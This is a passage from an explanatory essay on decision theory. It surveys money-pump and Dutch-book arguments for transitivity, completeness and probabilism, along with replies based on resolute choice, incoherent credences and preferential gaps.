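*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids the problem by putting the payment first. The academic holds A. The dean first offers to end the meeting for $1. If the academic refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B. If the academic refuses again, the dean offers to swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the series. Backward induction again starts from the last offer.

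| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: swap A for C | C | A | Accept |
| Second: swap A for B | B | C | Accept |
| First: keep A and pay $1 | A minus $1 | B | Accept |

The academic pays the dean $1 to stop making offers. By refusing three times, they could have kept both the contract and the dollar.

Every choice in the last column ends the series, so an academic who follows the table never has another choice to make. This allows a more careful argument, which requires only the assumption that the academic stays rational, and trusts their own rationality, at the steps they can reach without making a mistake.

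Suppose the academic could reach the third offer without making a mistake. They would then take C, and they would know this at the second offer. But they prefer B to C, so refusing the second offer would have been a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose they could reach the second offer without making a mistake. Refusing it would be a mistake, as just shown, so they would take B. They would know this at the first offer, and they prefer A minus $1 to B, so refusing the first offer would have been a mistake, which again contradicts the supposition. The only rational choice is therefore to pay at the first offer. The argument requires no assumption about what the academic would do after choosing irrationally.

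An academic with no foresight avoids this upfront pump. They refuse to pay for a contract they already hold, refuse to swap A for B, and then swap A for C. The upfront pump works only on people who look ahead, like the ambiguity-averse person who pays a cent to prevent a later swap, whereas the standard pump works only on people who don't.

The same method works for longer cycles, with more offers. If a cycle runs through a hundred options, the exploiter first asks for the payment, then offers the second option, the third, and so on up to the hundredth. At the last step, the agent prefers the hundredth option to the first. One step earlier, they prefer the ninety-ninth to the hundredth, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the payment. *Money-Pump Arguments* also describes a version that costs the agent more than $1,000,000, provided that adding a penny to every option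 would not change their preferences. The argument doesn't require a large loss, though, because paying even a cent for something one could have kept for free is exploitation.

### Deals worth accepting whatever comes next

Dougherty had earlier devised a money pump that doesn't rely on predictions. His character Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. In the "deluxe" pump, she starts with a pint of each. An ice-cream seller, Mr Whippee, offers her three pint-for-pint deals: strawberry for her vanilla and a little money, chocolate for her strawberry, and vanilla for her chocolate. She can accept or refuse each deal independently of the others. The table shows what she ends up with for each combination of choices about the second and third deals.

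| Second and third deals | If she accepts the first deal | If she refuses the first deal |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less money | 2 vanilla, 0 strawberry, 1 chocolate |
| Accepts only the second | 0 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, less money | 1 vanilla, 0 strawberry, 2 chocolate |
| Accepts only the third | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, 0 chocolate, less money | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 0 chocolate |
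| Refuses both | 0 vanilla, 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less money | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

In every row, accepting the first deal gives her one more pint of strawberry instead of a pint of vanilla and the money. She prefers the strawberry, so she is better off accepting, whatever she does later. The same is true of the second and third deals. She therefore accepts all three and ends up with the pints she started with and less money. She can foresee this, but it gives her no reason to refuse any deal, because refusing one would leave her with something she likes less.

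The pump doesn't require Jones to trust her future rationality, or even to have a view about it. But it works only if her preference between two flavours stays the same however much ice cream she has. Dougherty admits that the pump fails against someone whose preferences are cyclic for single pints but become transitive once they own two. It also can't be used on the academic, who can't hold three professorships at once and swap them one by one.

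The deluxe pump also assumes that Jones's choices don't influence each other. If accepting the first deal would cause her to accept the others, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should compare the top left cell of the table with the bottom right one, and refuse. Dougherty replies that her choices are independent as long as they don't change her preferences and she chooses only on the basis of those preferences. This seems reasonable, since the question is about someone with stable cyclic preferences. He regards his pump and Rabinowicz's as complements, so that a critic has to reject both kinds of reasoning. The upfront pump covers more cases than the deluxe pump and requires less trust than the repeated offers, so the argument now depends mostly on the upfront pump's premises.

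### The premises

The main premise of the upfront pump is what *Money-Pump Arguments* calls the Principle of Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. More exactly, suppose someone knows what offers an exploiter will make, and the only plan that rejects them all would leave that person with X. Another available plan would leave them with a worsened version of X, which they like less. According to the principle, it would be irrational to follow the second plan.

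One objection is that the academic may not have been able to keep A for free. At the first offer, they can't make their later self refuse B and C, so they seem unable to commit to refusing every offer. On this view, paying $1 is a sensible way to avoid something worse. Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible given the academic's preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because they are the only thing that stops the academic from refusing all three offers and keeping A.

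The argument also assumes, as the dean's original scheme did, that people will pay at least a little for anything they strictly prefer. Otherwise, people with cyclic preferences could protect themselves by never being willing to pay. This assumption seems too strong for someone who cares only about things that come in indivisible units, such as whole pennies, because even one penny might be too much. The exploiter can instead ask such a person for a small chance of a penny. The person then risks a loss for no gain, while the exploiter risks nothing.

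The argument also assumes that what is rational at each step depends only on the outcomes the agent can still reach. On this assumption, what the academic turned down earlier or planned to do is irrelevant when they weigh C against A at the third offer. Defenders of resolute choice, which means sticking to an adopted plan, reject this assumption.

Lastly, the series of offers has to be possible, though it need not be likely. Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if they would force someone to choose irrationally in even one possible situation, so it doesn't matter that deans rarely behave like this. Requiring possibility is still a substantive assumption, because some options cannot be offered in the required order.

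### From cycles to transitivity

The pumps so far exploit only agents whose strict preferences form a cycle. Suppose a second academic also prefers the full professorship (A) to the associate one (B), and B to the assistant one (C), but is indifferent between A and C because they think the extra $1,000 for C exactly makes up for its lower rank. These preferences violate transitivity without forming a strict cycle, and the upfront pump loses its last step because the academic has no need to swap A for C.

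The pump's failure is clearer with the coffee drinker who cares only about taste, and so prefers three lumps of sugar to one but is indifferent to a difference of one lump. Suppose they hold a cup with three lumps, and the exploiter asks for a cent to stop, then offers one lump, then two. If they refuse the offer of one lump, they may end up with two lumps or three after the last offer. Neither is worse than one lump and three is better, so they refuse it. They also refuse to pay the cent, since two lumps for free are at least as good as three lumps for a cent. They might make the even swaps that Davidson and colleagues described, but indifference doesn't require them to.

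*Money-Pump Arguments* offers two ways to turn such preferences into strict cycles. One is to break the indifference by making an option slightly worse. The second academic prefers A to B by enough that they also prefer A minus $1 to B. Since they are indifferent between C and A, they should prefer C to A minus $1. They then prefer B to C, C to A minus $1, and A minus $1 to B, so the dean can use the upfront pump on them if they start with B.

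Two small charges make the coffee drinker's preferences cyclic. They would rather pay two cents for three lumps than have one lump for free. But they would rather have two lumps for one cent than three for two cents, because those two cups taste the same to them and the first is cheaper. For the same reason, they would rather have one lump for free than two for one cent.

This method assumes that if someone is indifferent between two options, they will prefer one if the other is made slightly worse. That is a special case of transitivity, so the argument partly assumes its conclusion. Many supposed counterexamples to transitivity are also counterexamples to this assumption. For example, someone may be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip costs $1, even though they prefer the free Boston trip to the $1 one. Gustafsson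 answers that an indifference that survives small changes behaves like a preferential gap, so a money pump designed for gaps will work on it. The case for transitivity then depends on the disputed pump against gaps.

The other way, eventwise dominance, avoids this assumption. According to this principle, one should prefer one gamble to another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens, and better in some event with positive probability. Imagine the coffee drinker can choose among three gambles on the roll of a die.

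| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Gamble Y | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Gamble Z | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

If the die shows 1 or 2, X gives the drinker three lumps and Y gives one, so X is better. In the other two columns, they can't taste the difference between X and Y. They should therefore prefer X to Y. By the same reasoning, they should prefer Y to Z, because Z is worse when the die shows 5 or 6, and Z to X, because X is worse when it shows 3 or 4. These preferences form a strict cycle, so the upfront pump applies. Someone for whom an extra dollar doesn't settle the choice between Austin and Boston has no obvious reason to reject the principle behind this reasoning, which is why Gustafsson thinks it doesn't assume transitivity.

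The coffee drinker could still resist by saying that only the chances matter. With a fair die, each gamble gives a one-in-three chance of each cup, so they could be indifferent between all three gambles. They would then have to reject eventwise dominance, which has strong intuitive appeal. Gustafsson also concedes that the principle may partly assume Independence, another axiom of expected utility theory, which he later defends using transitivity. He thinks small worsenings are the better method in that respect.

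Both methods need completeness to establish full transitivity. Without it, someone might find A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C but have a preferential gap between A and C. This is intransitive, but there is no cycle for either method to strengthen. Even without completeness, both methods establish a rule that *Money-Pump Arguments* calls Strong Acyclicity: if each option in a list is at least as good as the next, the last is not strictly preferred to the first. The coffee drinker and the second academic both break this rule. Adding completeness gives transitivity. If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, Strong Acyclicity rules out a strict preference for C over A, so by completeness A is at least as good as C. Avoiding exploitation therefore requires full transitivity only if it also requires completeness, which philosophers dispute.

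A third argument, which also needs completeness, covers only strict preference but assumes less about indifference. The dean first asks the second academic, who holds A, for $1 to end the meeting. Each time the academic refuses, the dean makes another offer, first B, then C with a $1 bonus, and finally C without the bonus. At the last offer, the academic might take C or keep A. C with the bonus is better than C and, presumably, no worse than A, so they would accept it at the third offer. If the bonus is small enough, they still prefer B to C with the bonus, so they would take B at the second offer. They therefore pay $1 at the start. This argument needs to assume only that adding a bonus to one of two equally good options doesn't make it worse than the other. But this money pump doesn't work against the coffee drinker, because a bonus on the cup with two lumps could make it better than both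 the cup with one and the cup with three.

### Describing the options more finely

A driver who pays a garage to fit winter tyres every autumn and summer tyres every spring ends each year with the same tyres and less money. The driver isn't being exploited, because having winter tyres in January and having them in July are different outcomes. Perhaps the academic can use the same defence. They prefer A minus $1 to B in general, but they may prefer B to the more specific outcome of having A minus $1 when they could have kept A for free. They would then refuse the dean's first offer and end up with B without paying anything. If every option can be described in this much detail, any apparent cycle of preferences might not be a cycle, because options that looked the same might be different.

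*Money-Pump Arguments* replies that, without some limit on such descriptions, no sequence of choices could ever count as irrational. It proposes that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires people to be indifferent between them. This allows some fine distinctions, as in an example from the philosopher John Broome. Someone prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to mountaineering. But they prefer mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. Staying at home out of cowardice is a different outcome from just staying at home, so these preferences aren't really cyclic.

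The example also shows that whether a pump is possible depends on how we describe the options. Suppose we describe one option as "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome", and the person prefers mountaineering to it. This preference completes a cycle, but nobody could offer the person that choice, because mountaineering would then be an alternative too. Gustafsson proposes describing staying at home by whether it is cowardly, since the person may reasonably care about that. Under this description, someone could offer the person a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without cowardice, so the pump is possible.

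A coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two can still distinguish them indirectly, because two lumps taste the same as three and one lump doesn't. That gives the drinker a basis for treating the two cups as different outcomes. Without that basis, the proposal would seem to imply that one lump is the same outcome as three, even though they taste different. If people ought to be indifferent between cups that taste the same, then one lump counts as the same outcome as two, and two as the same outcome as three, so one must count as the same outcome as three.

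To apply the proposal to the academic, Gustafsson has to show that it is irrational to care about being pumped for its own sake. After the first refusal, the dean can no longer get a dollar out of the academic, so disliking being pumped doesn't affect how the academic responds to the second and third offers. The academic therefore expects to end up with B if they refuse to pay. They predict that A for free is already lost, and Gustafsson argues that they should treat it as a sunk cost. Preferring B to A minus $1 just because paying would count as being pumped would then be like finishing a bad meal because it was expensive.

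He compares this with a mother who has one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it but prefers to toss a coin, and once the coin has landed, she prefers to give the treat to the winner. She seems to care about something that might have happened but didn't. Gustafsson explains her preferences by saying that she reasonably cares about fairness, and that getting a treat fairly is a different outcome from getting it unfairly.

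Minding being pumped is less clearly unreasonable. Many people would give up a little to avoid being made a fool of, and if the humiliation bothers them, it is a harm like any other. More importantly, no money pump can show that this concern is irrational, because anyone who has it strongly enough avoids the pump. Gustafsson acknowledges that limits on what people may care about go beyond a purely formal theory of choice. The academic's exploitability counts against their cyclic preferences only if we accept those limits first.

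### Endless offers

Transitive preferences protect people with foresight from exploitation through any finite series of offers, at least when their preferences are complete and the results are certain. Suppose that someone would end up with A if they refused every offer. If they reach the last offer by refusing all the others, they will choose something at least as good as A, since they can still get A by refusing. Refusing the offer before it therefore leads to something at least as good as A. They will choose something at least as good as the result of refusing, and so, by transitivity, at least as good as A. The same reasoning applies to each earlier offer, back to the first, so they can't end up with A minus $1. The first academic also chooses the option they prefer at every step, taking C over A, B over C, and A minus $1 over B, but without transitivity the final result can still be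 worse than A.

This proof starts from the last offer, so it doesn't cover an endless series, which has no last offer. In one such series, each offer adds to a person's money, but anyone who accepts them all must return the money and pay a penalty. Someone who prefers more money to less seems to have a reason to accept each offer. If accepting them all is rational, this person can be exploited despite having transitive preferences, and money pumps are not an objection to cyclic preferences in particular.

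*Money-Pump Arguments* argues that accepting every offer can't be rational. Suppose it were required. At the first offer, the person would predict that they'd accept all the later ones, so accepting would lead to the penalty and refusing would leave them with A. They would therefore be required to refuse, which is a contradiction. To show that accepting every offer isn't even permitted, Gustafsson adds the cautious principle that it is irrational to choose an option that could rationally lead to something worse than anything the alternative could. If accepting every offer were permitted, accepting the first could rationally lead to the penalty, which is worse than anything refusing could lead to, so the principle would forbid accepting it.

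Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had reached the opposite conclusion in 2004. They argued that people who can neither bind themselves to a plan nor influence their later choices must accept every offer and incur the penalty. Gustafsson's proof assumes neither ability, but it does assume that people predict their later choices and act on those predictions.

It is harder to say what the person should do instead. They can't stop at the first opportunity in every such series, because an exploiter could begin by offering to call the whole thing off for a small fee, and they would then pay for what they could have kept for free. They could decide to stop after some enormous number of dollars, but on reaching that number they would have no reason not to continue. They could turn down each offer with some tiny probability, which guarantees that they will stop eventually, but when the random outcome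 is to stop, they will be tempted to randomize again. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that they should refuse to pay the fee and then stop with exactly what they had at the start, since any other stopping point would be arbitrary.

This avoids exploitation, since passing up gains doesn't count as being exploited. But it means turning down a free million dollars, and it is strange to call that rational.

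## Can someone break the rules and still avoid exploitation?

If someone could break the rules without becoming exploitable, the exploitability view would give no reason to call them irrational. Philosophers have proposed several ways to do this, some based on how people turn credences into bets and others on how people choose when offers come one after another.

### Weighing both results of a bet

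Suppose Ben has credence 0.8 that a horse will win and 0.6 that it won't. If he pays up to $0.80 for a $1 bet on the horse and up to $0.60 for a $1 bet against it, a bookmaker can sell him both for $1.40 and pay back only $1. But Ben could instead multiply each possible gain or loss by his credence that it will happen, and accept the bet if the total is above zero. If the $1 bet on the horse costs $0.70, the total is 0.8 × $0.30 − 0.6 × $0.70, which is −$0.18, so he refuses.

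He breaks even at the price *q* for which 0.8(1 − *q*) = 0.6*q*, which is 0.8/1.4, or about $0.57. By the same calculation, his price for the bet against the horse is 0.6/1.4, or about $0.43. The two prices add up to exactly $1, so no bookmaker can make a certain profit from them, even though his credences add up to 1.4.

In *Incoherence without Exploitability*, Hedden (2014) argued that people should choose in this way even if their credences are incoherent, and that some incoherent people are therefore safe from Dutch books. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the usual link between credences and prices assumes that someone's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, which Hedden calls Negation Coherence. This follows from the second and third axioms, so anyone who argues for the axioms from the usual prices is already assuming part of the conclusion.

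The two methods also give different values for Ben's own money. On the usual method, he compares a bet worth $0.80 with a price of $0.70, and buys. But he could also weight the $0.70 by both credences, as Pruss (2014) does in a similar example. Keeping the money is then worth 0.8 × $0.70 + 0.6 × $0.70, or $0.98, more than the bet is worth. This is a strange value for seventy cents, but Pruss replies that "we shouldn't expect things to look right with inconsistent probabilities".

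Some incoherent people can still be exploited. In *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, Wroński and Godziszewski (2017) divide a person's credence in a claim by the sum of their credences in the claim and its negation, which gives prices like Ben's. They prove that the person is safe from Dutch books exactly when these prices obey the probability axioms. Suppose someone has credence 1/3 that each of three horses will win a race, and credence 1/2 that one of any given pair will win. Their price for a $1 bet on each horse is 1/3 divided by 5/6, or $0.40. A bookmaker can sell them all three bets for $1.20 and pay back only $1, whichever horse wins.

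Some much stranger credences also avoid a Dutch book. In one example, which Wroński and Godziszewski call "wild", a person has credences of −1/3, 2/3 and −1 in three possibilities, and a credence of −3 that one of the three is true. With suitable credences in the pairs, the prices come out as 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and nobody can make a Dutch book against this person. Wroński and Godziszewski allow that the person might be exploitable in some other way. If not, anyone who holds the exploitability view has to accept a credence of −3 in a certainty.

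### Swapping a better option for a worse one

In *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, Pettigrew (2018) doubts that incoherent people should always value bets in Hedden's way. Suppose Dima and Esther both have credence 0 that it won't rain, but Dima has credence 0.01 that it will and Esther has credence 0.99. On Hedden's method, the possible loss has no weight for either of them, so both should pay £99 for a bet that returns £100 if it rains. Surely Dima may refuse, because she thinks rain is very unlikely. In other cases, Hedden's method does better than the usual one. On the usual method, someone with credence 0.99 in both a claim and its negation would pay £98 for a bet that returns £100 if the claim is true, although they are equally confident that they will lose.

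Pettigrew suggests that both methods might be permissible. A Dutch book would then show that incoherent credences permit a sure loss, even if they don't require one. But Pettigrew also argues against using only Hedden's method, based on an example of Hedden's with three possibilities. Someone has credence 0.7 in the first and 0 in "the second or the third", but also 0.8 in "the first or the second" and 0 in the third. They have to choose between two options.

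| | First | Second | Third | Value by Hedden's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 78 | 77 | 77 | 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 |
| Option 2 | 74 | 74 | 75 | 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2 |

Option 1 is better in every case, but the person values option 2 more highly. Pettigrew argues that being safe from Dutch books should not reassure someone who chooses like this, because a Dutch book is bad for the same reason their choice is bad. Refusing the bets would have been better whatever happened. If this person already held option 1, a trader could also exploit them directly by offering option 2 in exchange, and they would accept and end up at least two units worse off.

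Ben can make the same mistake. Suppose he is certain that the horse will either win or not, and he values a guaranteed dollar at $1. A ticket pays $0.90 if the horse wins and $0.80 if it doesn't. Ben values the ticket at 0.8 × $0.90 + 0.6 × $0.80, or $1.20, so he would give up the dollar for it. Pettigrew proves that people are sure to avoid such choices only if their credences are a probability function's values multiplied by a fixed number no greater than 1. These people might still have credence 0.8 in a logical truth and 0 in its negation. Pettigrew applies the lesson of Dima to them, that the usual price is right when someone's credence in the negation is 0. They would then sell for $0.80 a bet that is certain to cost them $1.

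Ben could avoid being exploited by following Pruss's suggestion that people compare two options using the same set of possibilities for both. If he values the dollar by asking what he'd have if the horse won and what he'd have if it didn't, it is worth $1.40 to him, so he keeps it. This works for one horse, but not for the bettor with three horses, who divides up the possibilities differently for each bet.

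The possibilities someone considers can also change their decision. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Cináed has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. He also has credence 0.2 in each of "rain with wind" and "rain without wind", and 0.3 in each of the two dry possibilities. He must pay £4 for either a bet that pays £10 if it rains or one that pays £10 if it doesn't. If he thinks only about rain, the bet on rain is better. If he also considers the wind, the bet on no rain is better. Hedden answers that such credences are irrational because they recommend incompatible choices. He seems right that they are irrational, but his reason is much closer to the inconsistency view.

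### Valuing all one's bets together

Pruss (2021), in *Avoiding Dutch Books despite inconsistent credences*, shows how a much larger group of people with incoherent credences can avoid exploitation. They must have credence 0 in contradictions and 1 in logical truths, and they must never be more confident of a claim than of anything it implies. Ben meets these conditions if his only mistake is that his credences about the horse add up to 1.4.

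Using Pruss's method, Ben values an option by taking its worst result and adding each possible improvement on it, weighted by his credence that he will get at least that much. If he pays $0.75 for a bet on the horse, the worst result is a loss of $0.75, and he has credence 0.8 that he will do $1 better. The bet is worth −$0.75 + $0.80, or $0.05, so he buys it. A bet against the horse at $0.55 would also be worth $0.05 by itself, but he values it together with the bet he already has. The two bets would cost $1.30 and return a certain $1, so together they are worth −$0.30, and he refuses the second.

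This protects him however many bets the bookmaker offers. Pruss (2019) explains in *Previsions for inconsistent credences and arguments for probabilism* that someone who starts with nothing and never accepts a bet that lowers the value of everything they hold will never hold a total worth less than zero. A set of bets that lost money in every case would be worth less than zero, so they will never hold such a set. Ben also keeps the certain dollar, because the ticket is now worth only $0.80 + 0.8 × $0.10, or $0.88.

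Someone using this method rejects the assumption that bets they find acceptable one at a time are also acceptable together. The traveller who needs bus fare rejected it too, but could have accepted both bets at lower stakes. Ben would refuse the second bet even at stakes of one cent, because buying either bet makes the other unattractive to him. Which bet he buys therefore depends on which one the bookmaker offers first.

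Pruss's theorem covers offers that arrive in sequence, but not what the bettor learns between them, so the method may not protect someone who gets new information between offers. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in red and 0.6 in black for the mystery urn, and 0.5 in each colour for the familiar one. They will value a ticket on either colour more highly if it is for the mystery urn, which makes them ambiguity-seeking. Pruss's method also gives every option a definite value, so they have no preferential gaps. Elga and Gustafsson's money pump was designed for people with both features, and it should work on this person too if news affects their preferences in the way the argument requires.

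### Refusing, remembering and planning

The simplest way to avoid losing money is to refuse every offer, but, as with Ann, this leaves the attitudes themselves just as exploitable. It can also mean missing a trade one would prefer to make. The academic with cyclic preferences would have to turn down contract C even if a dean offered it in exchange for A at no charge, with no further offers to follow.

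A more selective rule is never to choose anything worse than an option one has already turned down or given up. In the dean's original scheme, the academic gives up A for C and then refuses B, because B is worse than A. The rule also stops the upfront pump, in which the dean first asks for a dollar to end the meeting, then offers B, and then offers C. If the academic refuses to pay, the rule forbids taking B, because B is worse than the A minus $1 they turned down. It also forbids taking C, because C is worse than B, which they have also turned down. So they keep A and the dollar.

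But people with cyclic preferences can't always follow this rule. If the dean offers B, then C, then C again, the academic refuses B because A is better, and refuses C because it is worse than B. At the last offer, the rule forbids both C, which is still worse than B, and A, which is worse than the C they have now turned down.

Resolute choice avoids this difficulty because the academic only needs to pick a plan and stick to it. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the idea in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He argued that people can follow a plan even when they would otherwise have chosen differently, and that they can do better this way than by only predicting their later choices. In the upfront pump, three plans avoid paying the dean.

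| Plan | Result | Offer the academic must refuse despite preferring it to that result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every offer | A | C, at the third offer |
| Accept only the third offer | C | B, at the second offer |
| Accept only the second offer | B | A minus $1, at the first offer |

Each plan requires the academic to go against a preference once. Cyclic preferences make this unavoidable, because whichever contract they plan to end up with, they will have to refuse one they prefer.

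The upfront pump assumes that only options still within reach matter, which defenders of resolute choice deny. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends the assumption by comparing past options to sunk costs. Gustafsson also argues that, because people make one choice at a time, a rule about a whole series of choices can't guide anyone unless it makes some particular choice in the series irrational.

A defender of resolute choice can accept the second argument and say that taking C at the third offer is irrational because the academic still intends to keep A. The academic has that intention when choosing, so it can guide the choice. The point about sunk costs is harder to answer. By the third offer, the dean can no longer collect the dollar, so the academic doesn't need the plan to protect it. The defender also can't say that the plan leads to the best contract. They can consistently deny that only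 reachable options matter, but they have to explain why the academic should take the less preferred contract.

Another approach, self-regulation, doesn't require this kind of commitment. A self-regulating person avoids, if they can, any choice that might lead, through later rational choices, to an outcome they wouldn't have picked if offered all the possible outcomes at once. The academic wouldn't have picked A minus $1, since A is better in every respect, so they refuse to pay the dean and end up with B. Gustafsson objects that refusing is irrational because it ignores their preference for A minus $1 over B. But self-regulation requires setting that preference aside, so this objection alone may not persuade the academic.

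He therefore constructs a money pump that works even on self-regulating people. In a version with contracts, the dean will randomly give the academic contract A, B or C, with equal chances. After the draw, the dean will offer, for $2, to swap it for one the academic prefers. If the academic would pay that much, they expect to accept. Before the draw, the dean offers to take $1 to cancel the later offer.

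| Contract drawn | If the academic pays $1 first | If the academic waits and swaps |
|---|---|---|
| A | A minus $1 | C minus $2 |
| B | B minus $1 | A minus $2 |
| C | C minus $1 | B minus $2 |

Both columns give the academic a one-in-three chance of each contract, but the second costs a dollar more. The academic should therefore prefer the first, where they keep the contract they draw and pay nothing, but they know they will accept the swap. Since they can't avoid a result they wouldn't have picked, self-regulation allows them to pay the dollar. A resolute academic could save the dollar by planning to refuse the swap, but would then have to turn down a contract they prefer even after paying the dollar.

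### Preferences too slight to pay for

Suppose a record collector always chooses the cheaper deal and considers the sleeve only when two deals cost the same. At equal prices, the collector's preferences are cyclic: red sleeves over blue, blue over green, and green over red. A trader can get the collector to swap all the way round the cycle for free, but can't charge even a penny for a swap, because the collector would rather keep the penny than get a better sleeve. A swap that carries only a small chance of losing a penny won't work either, since any chance of losing money matters more to the collector than the sleeve.

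The trader could instead ask the collector to accept a small scratch on the record. But if the colour of the sleeve is what the collector cares about least, any loss would matter more to them than getting the colour they prefer, so no pump can work.

*Money-Pump Arguments* rules out such a collector by requiring that any rational person with a strict preference give up at least a little for it. This seems reasonable for most preferences about jobs or fruit. But under this requirement the collector counts as irrational before any trade takes place, and the collector's trades can't support the requirement because they never lead to a loss. For a related axiom, Continuity, Gustafsson finds only an argument that is "almost a money-pump argument".

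On the exploitability view, then, the collector's preferences seem not to be irrational. But the view is meant to explain why intransitive preferences are irrational, and the collector's are as intransitive as the academic's, so it doesn't help to reply that preferences this slight hardly matter.

### Preferential gaps

Preferential gaps give the best case for a policy that prevents exploitation. Suppose someone has an apple and can't compare it with an orange, even if choosing one of them also means losing a few cents. A trader offers to swap the apple for the orange, and then the orange for the apple minus a cent. Neither trade goes against the person's preferences, so they might accept both and end up with the same apple and one cent less.

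They might also keep the orange, in which case the trader has only exchanged one fruit for another. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. The upfront pump is forcing for people with cyclic preferences. The fruit trades are non-forcing because the person could rationally accept or refuse either one. A non-forcing pump shows at most that someone's preferences permit a loss, which they could avoid with a rule for choosing between options when they have no preference.

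The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes such a rule in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). He disputes the claim that advanced artificial agents must maximise expected utility or else follow plans that are worse than others available to them. Under his rule, an agent who has turned down an option never later chooses anything it likes less than that option. After giving up the apple, the person with the fruit won't accept the apple minus a cent. The same rule sometimes left the academic with no permitted choice, but the person with the fruit doesn't have to refuse anything they prefer, because they have no preference between the orange and the apple minus a cent.

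Gustafsson agrees that people with gaps can avoid the fruit trades, but he thinks they should do so by refusing the first one. He argues that making both trades is irrational, so at least one of them must be irrational, unless the fault lies in the person's preferences. It can't be the second, because by then the original apple is gone and the person doesn't prefer the orange to what they would get for it, so it must be the first. What someone will do later can't affect whether their choice now is rational, so making the first trade is irrational even if they would then keep the orange. He concludes that people with gaps should refuse any choice that could lead to a worse version of what they could have now and can't lead to anything they prefer.

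This caution makes a forcing pump possible. The trader makes four offers to the person with the apple, and accepting any of them ends the series. Someone who refuses them all keeps the apple for free. The last offer is again the easiest place to start.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Possible results of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth: swap the apple for the orange and pay 1 cent | Orange minus 1 cent | Apple | Either |
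| Third: swap the apple for the orange | Orange | Apple, or orange minus 1 cent | Accept |
| Second: keep the apple and pay 2 cents | Apple minus 2 cents | Orange | Either |
| First: keep the apple and pay 1 cent | Apple minus 1 cent | Orange, or apple minus 2 cents | Accept |

At the third offer, refusing might lead to the orange minus a cent and can't lead to anything better than the orange, so a cautious person accepts. At the first offer, refusing might lead to the apple minus two cents and can't lead to anything better than the apple minus one cent, so they pay the cent.

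The money pump works only if the person still can't compare the two options after either one is made slightly worse. Gustafsson assumes that if this holds for a small worsening of one option, it should also hold for some small worsening of the other. This is plausible for apples and oranges.

Thornley's rule also stops this pump. A person who has refused the orange at the third offer won't accept the orange minus one cent at the fourth, so they will keep the apple. At the second offer, they won't accept the apple minus two cents, because they have already turned down the apple minus one cent. So refusing the first offer leaves them with either the apple or the orange. Neither is worse than the apple minus one cent, and the apple is better, so the same caution that led them to pay now leads them to refuse.

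Gustafsson rejects the rule for the same reason he rejects other forms of resolute choice. At the fourth offer, the orange at its original price is no longer available, so the person has no reason to rule out the orange minus a cent. He adds that wanting to avoid money pumps can't justify the rule by itself, since adopting complete preferences would avoid them too. This second objection doesn't help show that completeness is required, because if either completing their preferences or following a rule would protect people from exploitation, non-exploitability gives them no reason to choose completeness over the rule.

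The first objection is serious but has less force here than against the academic. To follow a plan to keep A, the academic has to refuse something they prefer, whereas Thornley's rule applies only when a person's preferences don't decide between two options. People have to decide such cases somehow. If choosing the apple because of a coin toss isn't irrational, it's hard to see why choosing it because of what one has already turned down would be. Gustafsson would reply that choosing the apple is permissible but that the rule can't make it required. Even so, someone who reliably follows the rule, and knows it, will never be exploited in this way. Anyone who insists that this person should still fear choosing the orange minus a cent has to hold that the person's confidence in their own habits doesn't affect what is rational. Gustafsson says roughly this about people who are certain how they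 will break ties, but a defender of gaps can reasonably disagree.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns this kind of policy into a formal choice rule and proves that agents who follow it avoid plans that are worse than others they could have followed. In the simple case where results are certain and strict preferences never form a circle, at least one of the results an agent can reach at the start isn't worse than any other. Otherwise, the agent could keep moving to a better result until they came back to one they had left, which would be a circle. The agent can get such a result by avoiding, at each step, choices that would put all such results out of reach. Nothing they could have had is better than what they end up with, so nobody has exploited them, and they have never had to refuse something they preferred to it.

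The economist Michael Mandler had earlier defended a simpler policy in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Intransitivity of Choice* (2005). People with gaps in their preferences can keep what they have unless they are offered something they strictly prefer. Each trade is then an improvement, so if their strict preferences are transitive, no series of trades can leave them worse off.

The choices of someone with incomplete preferences may look intransitive to an observer who doesn't know which options the person leaves unranked. Suppose a person with an apple keeps it when offered an orange, but would have kept the orange if they had started with it and been offered an apple plus a cent. An observer who took each choice to show that the chosen option was at least as good would conclude that the apple is at least as good as the orange, and the orange at least as good as the apple plus a cent,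 even though the person prefers the apple plus a cent to the apple. Mandler therefore distinguishes preferences as judgements about what is better from preferences as patterns of choice. Someone can avoid exploitation even if their judgements are incomplete and their choices are intransitive. Refusing these swaps does forgo some gains, because the person could have swapped the apple for the orange and then the orange for the apple plus a cent.

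### Preferences and the policies that protect them

A policy that protects someone from exploitation may show that their attitudes are harmless, or it may stop those attitudes from affecting what they do. In the second case, the person is safe only because they act as if they had different attitudes.

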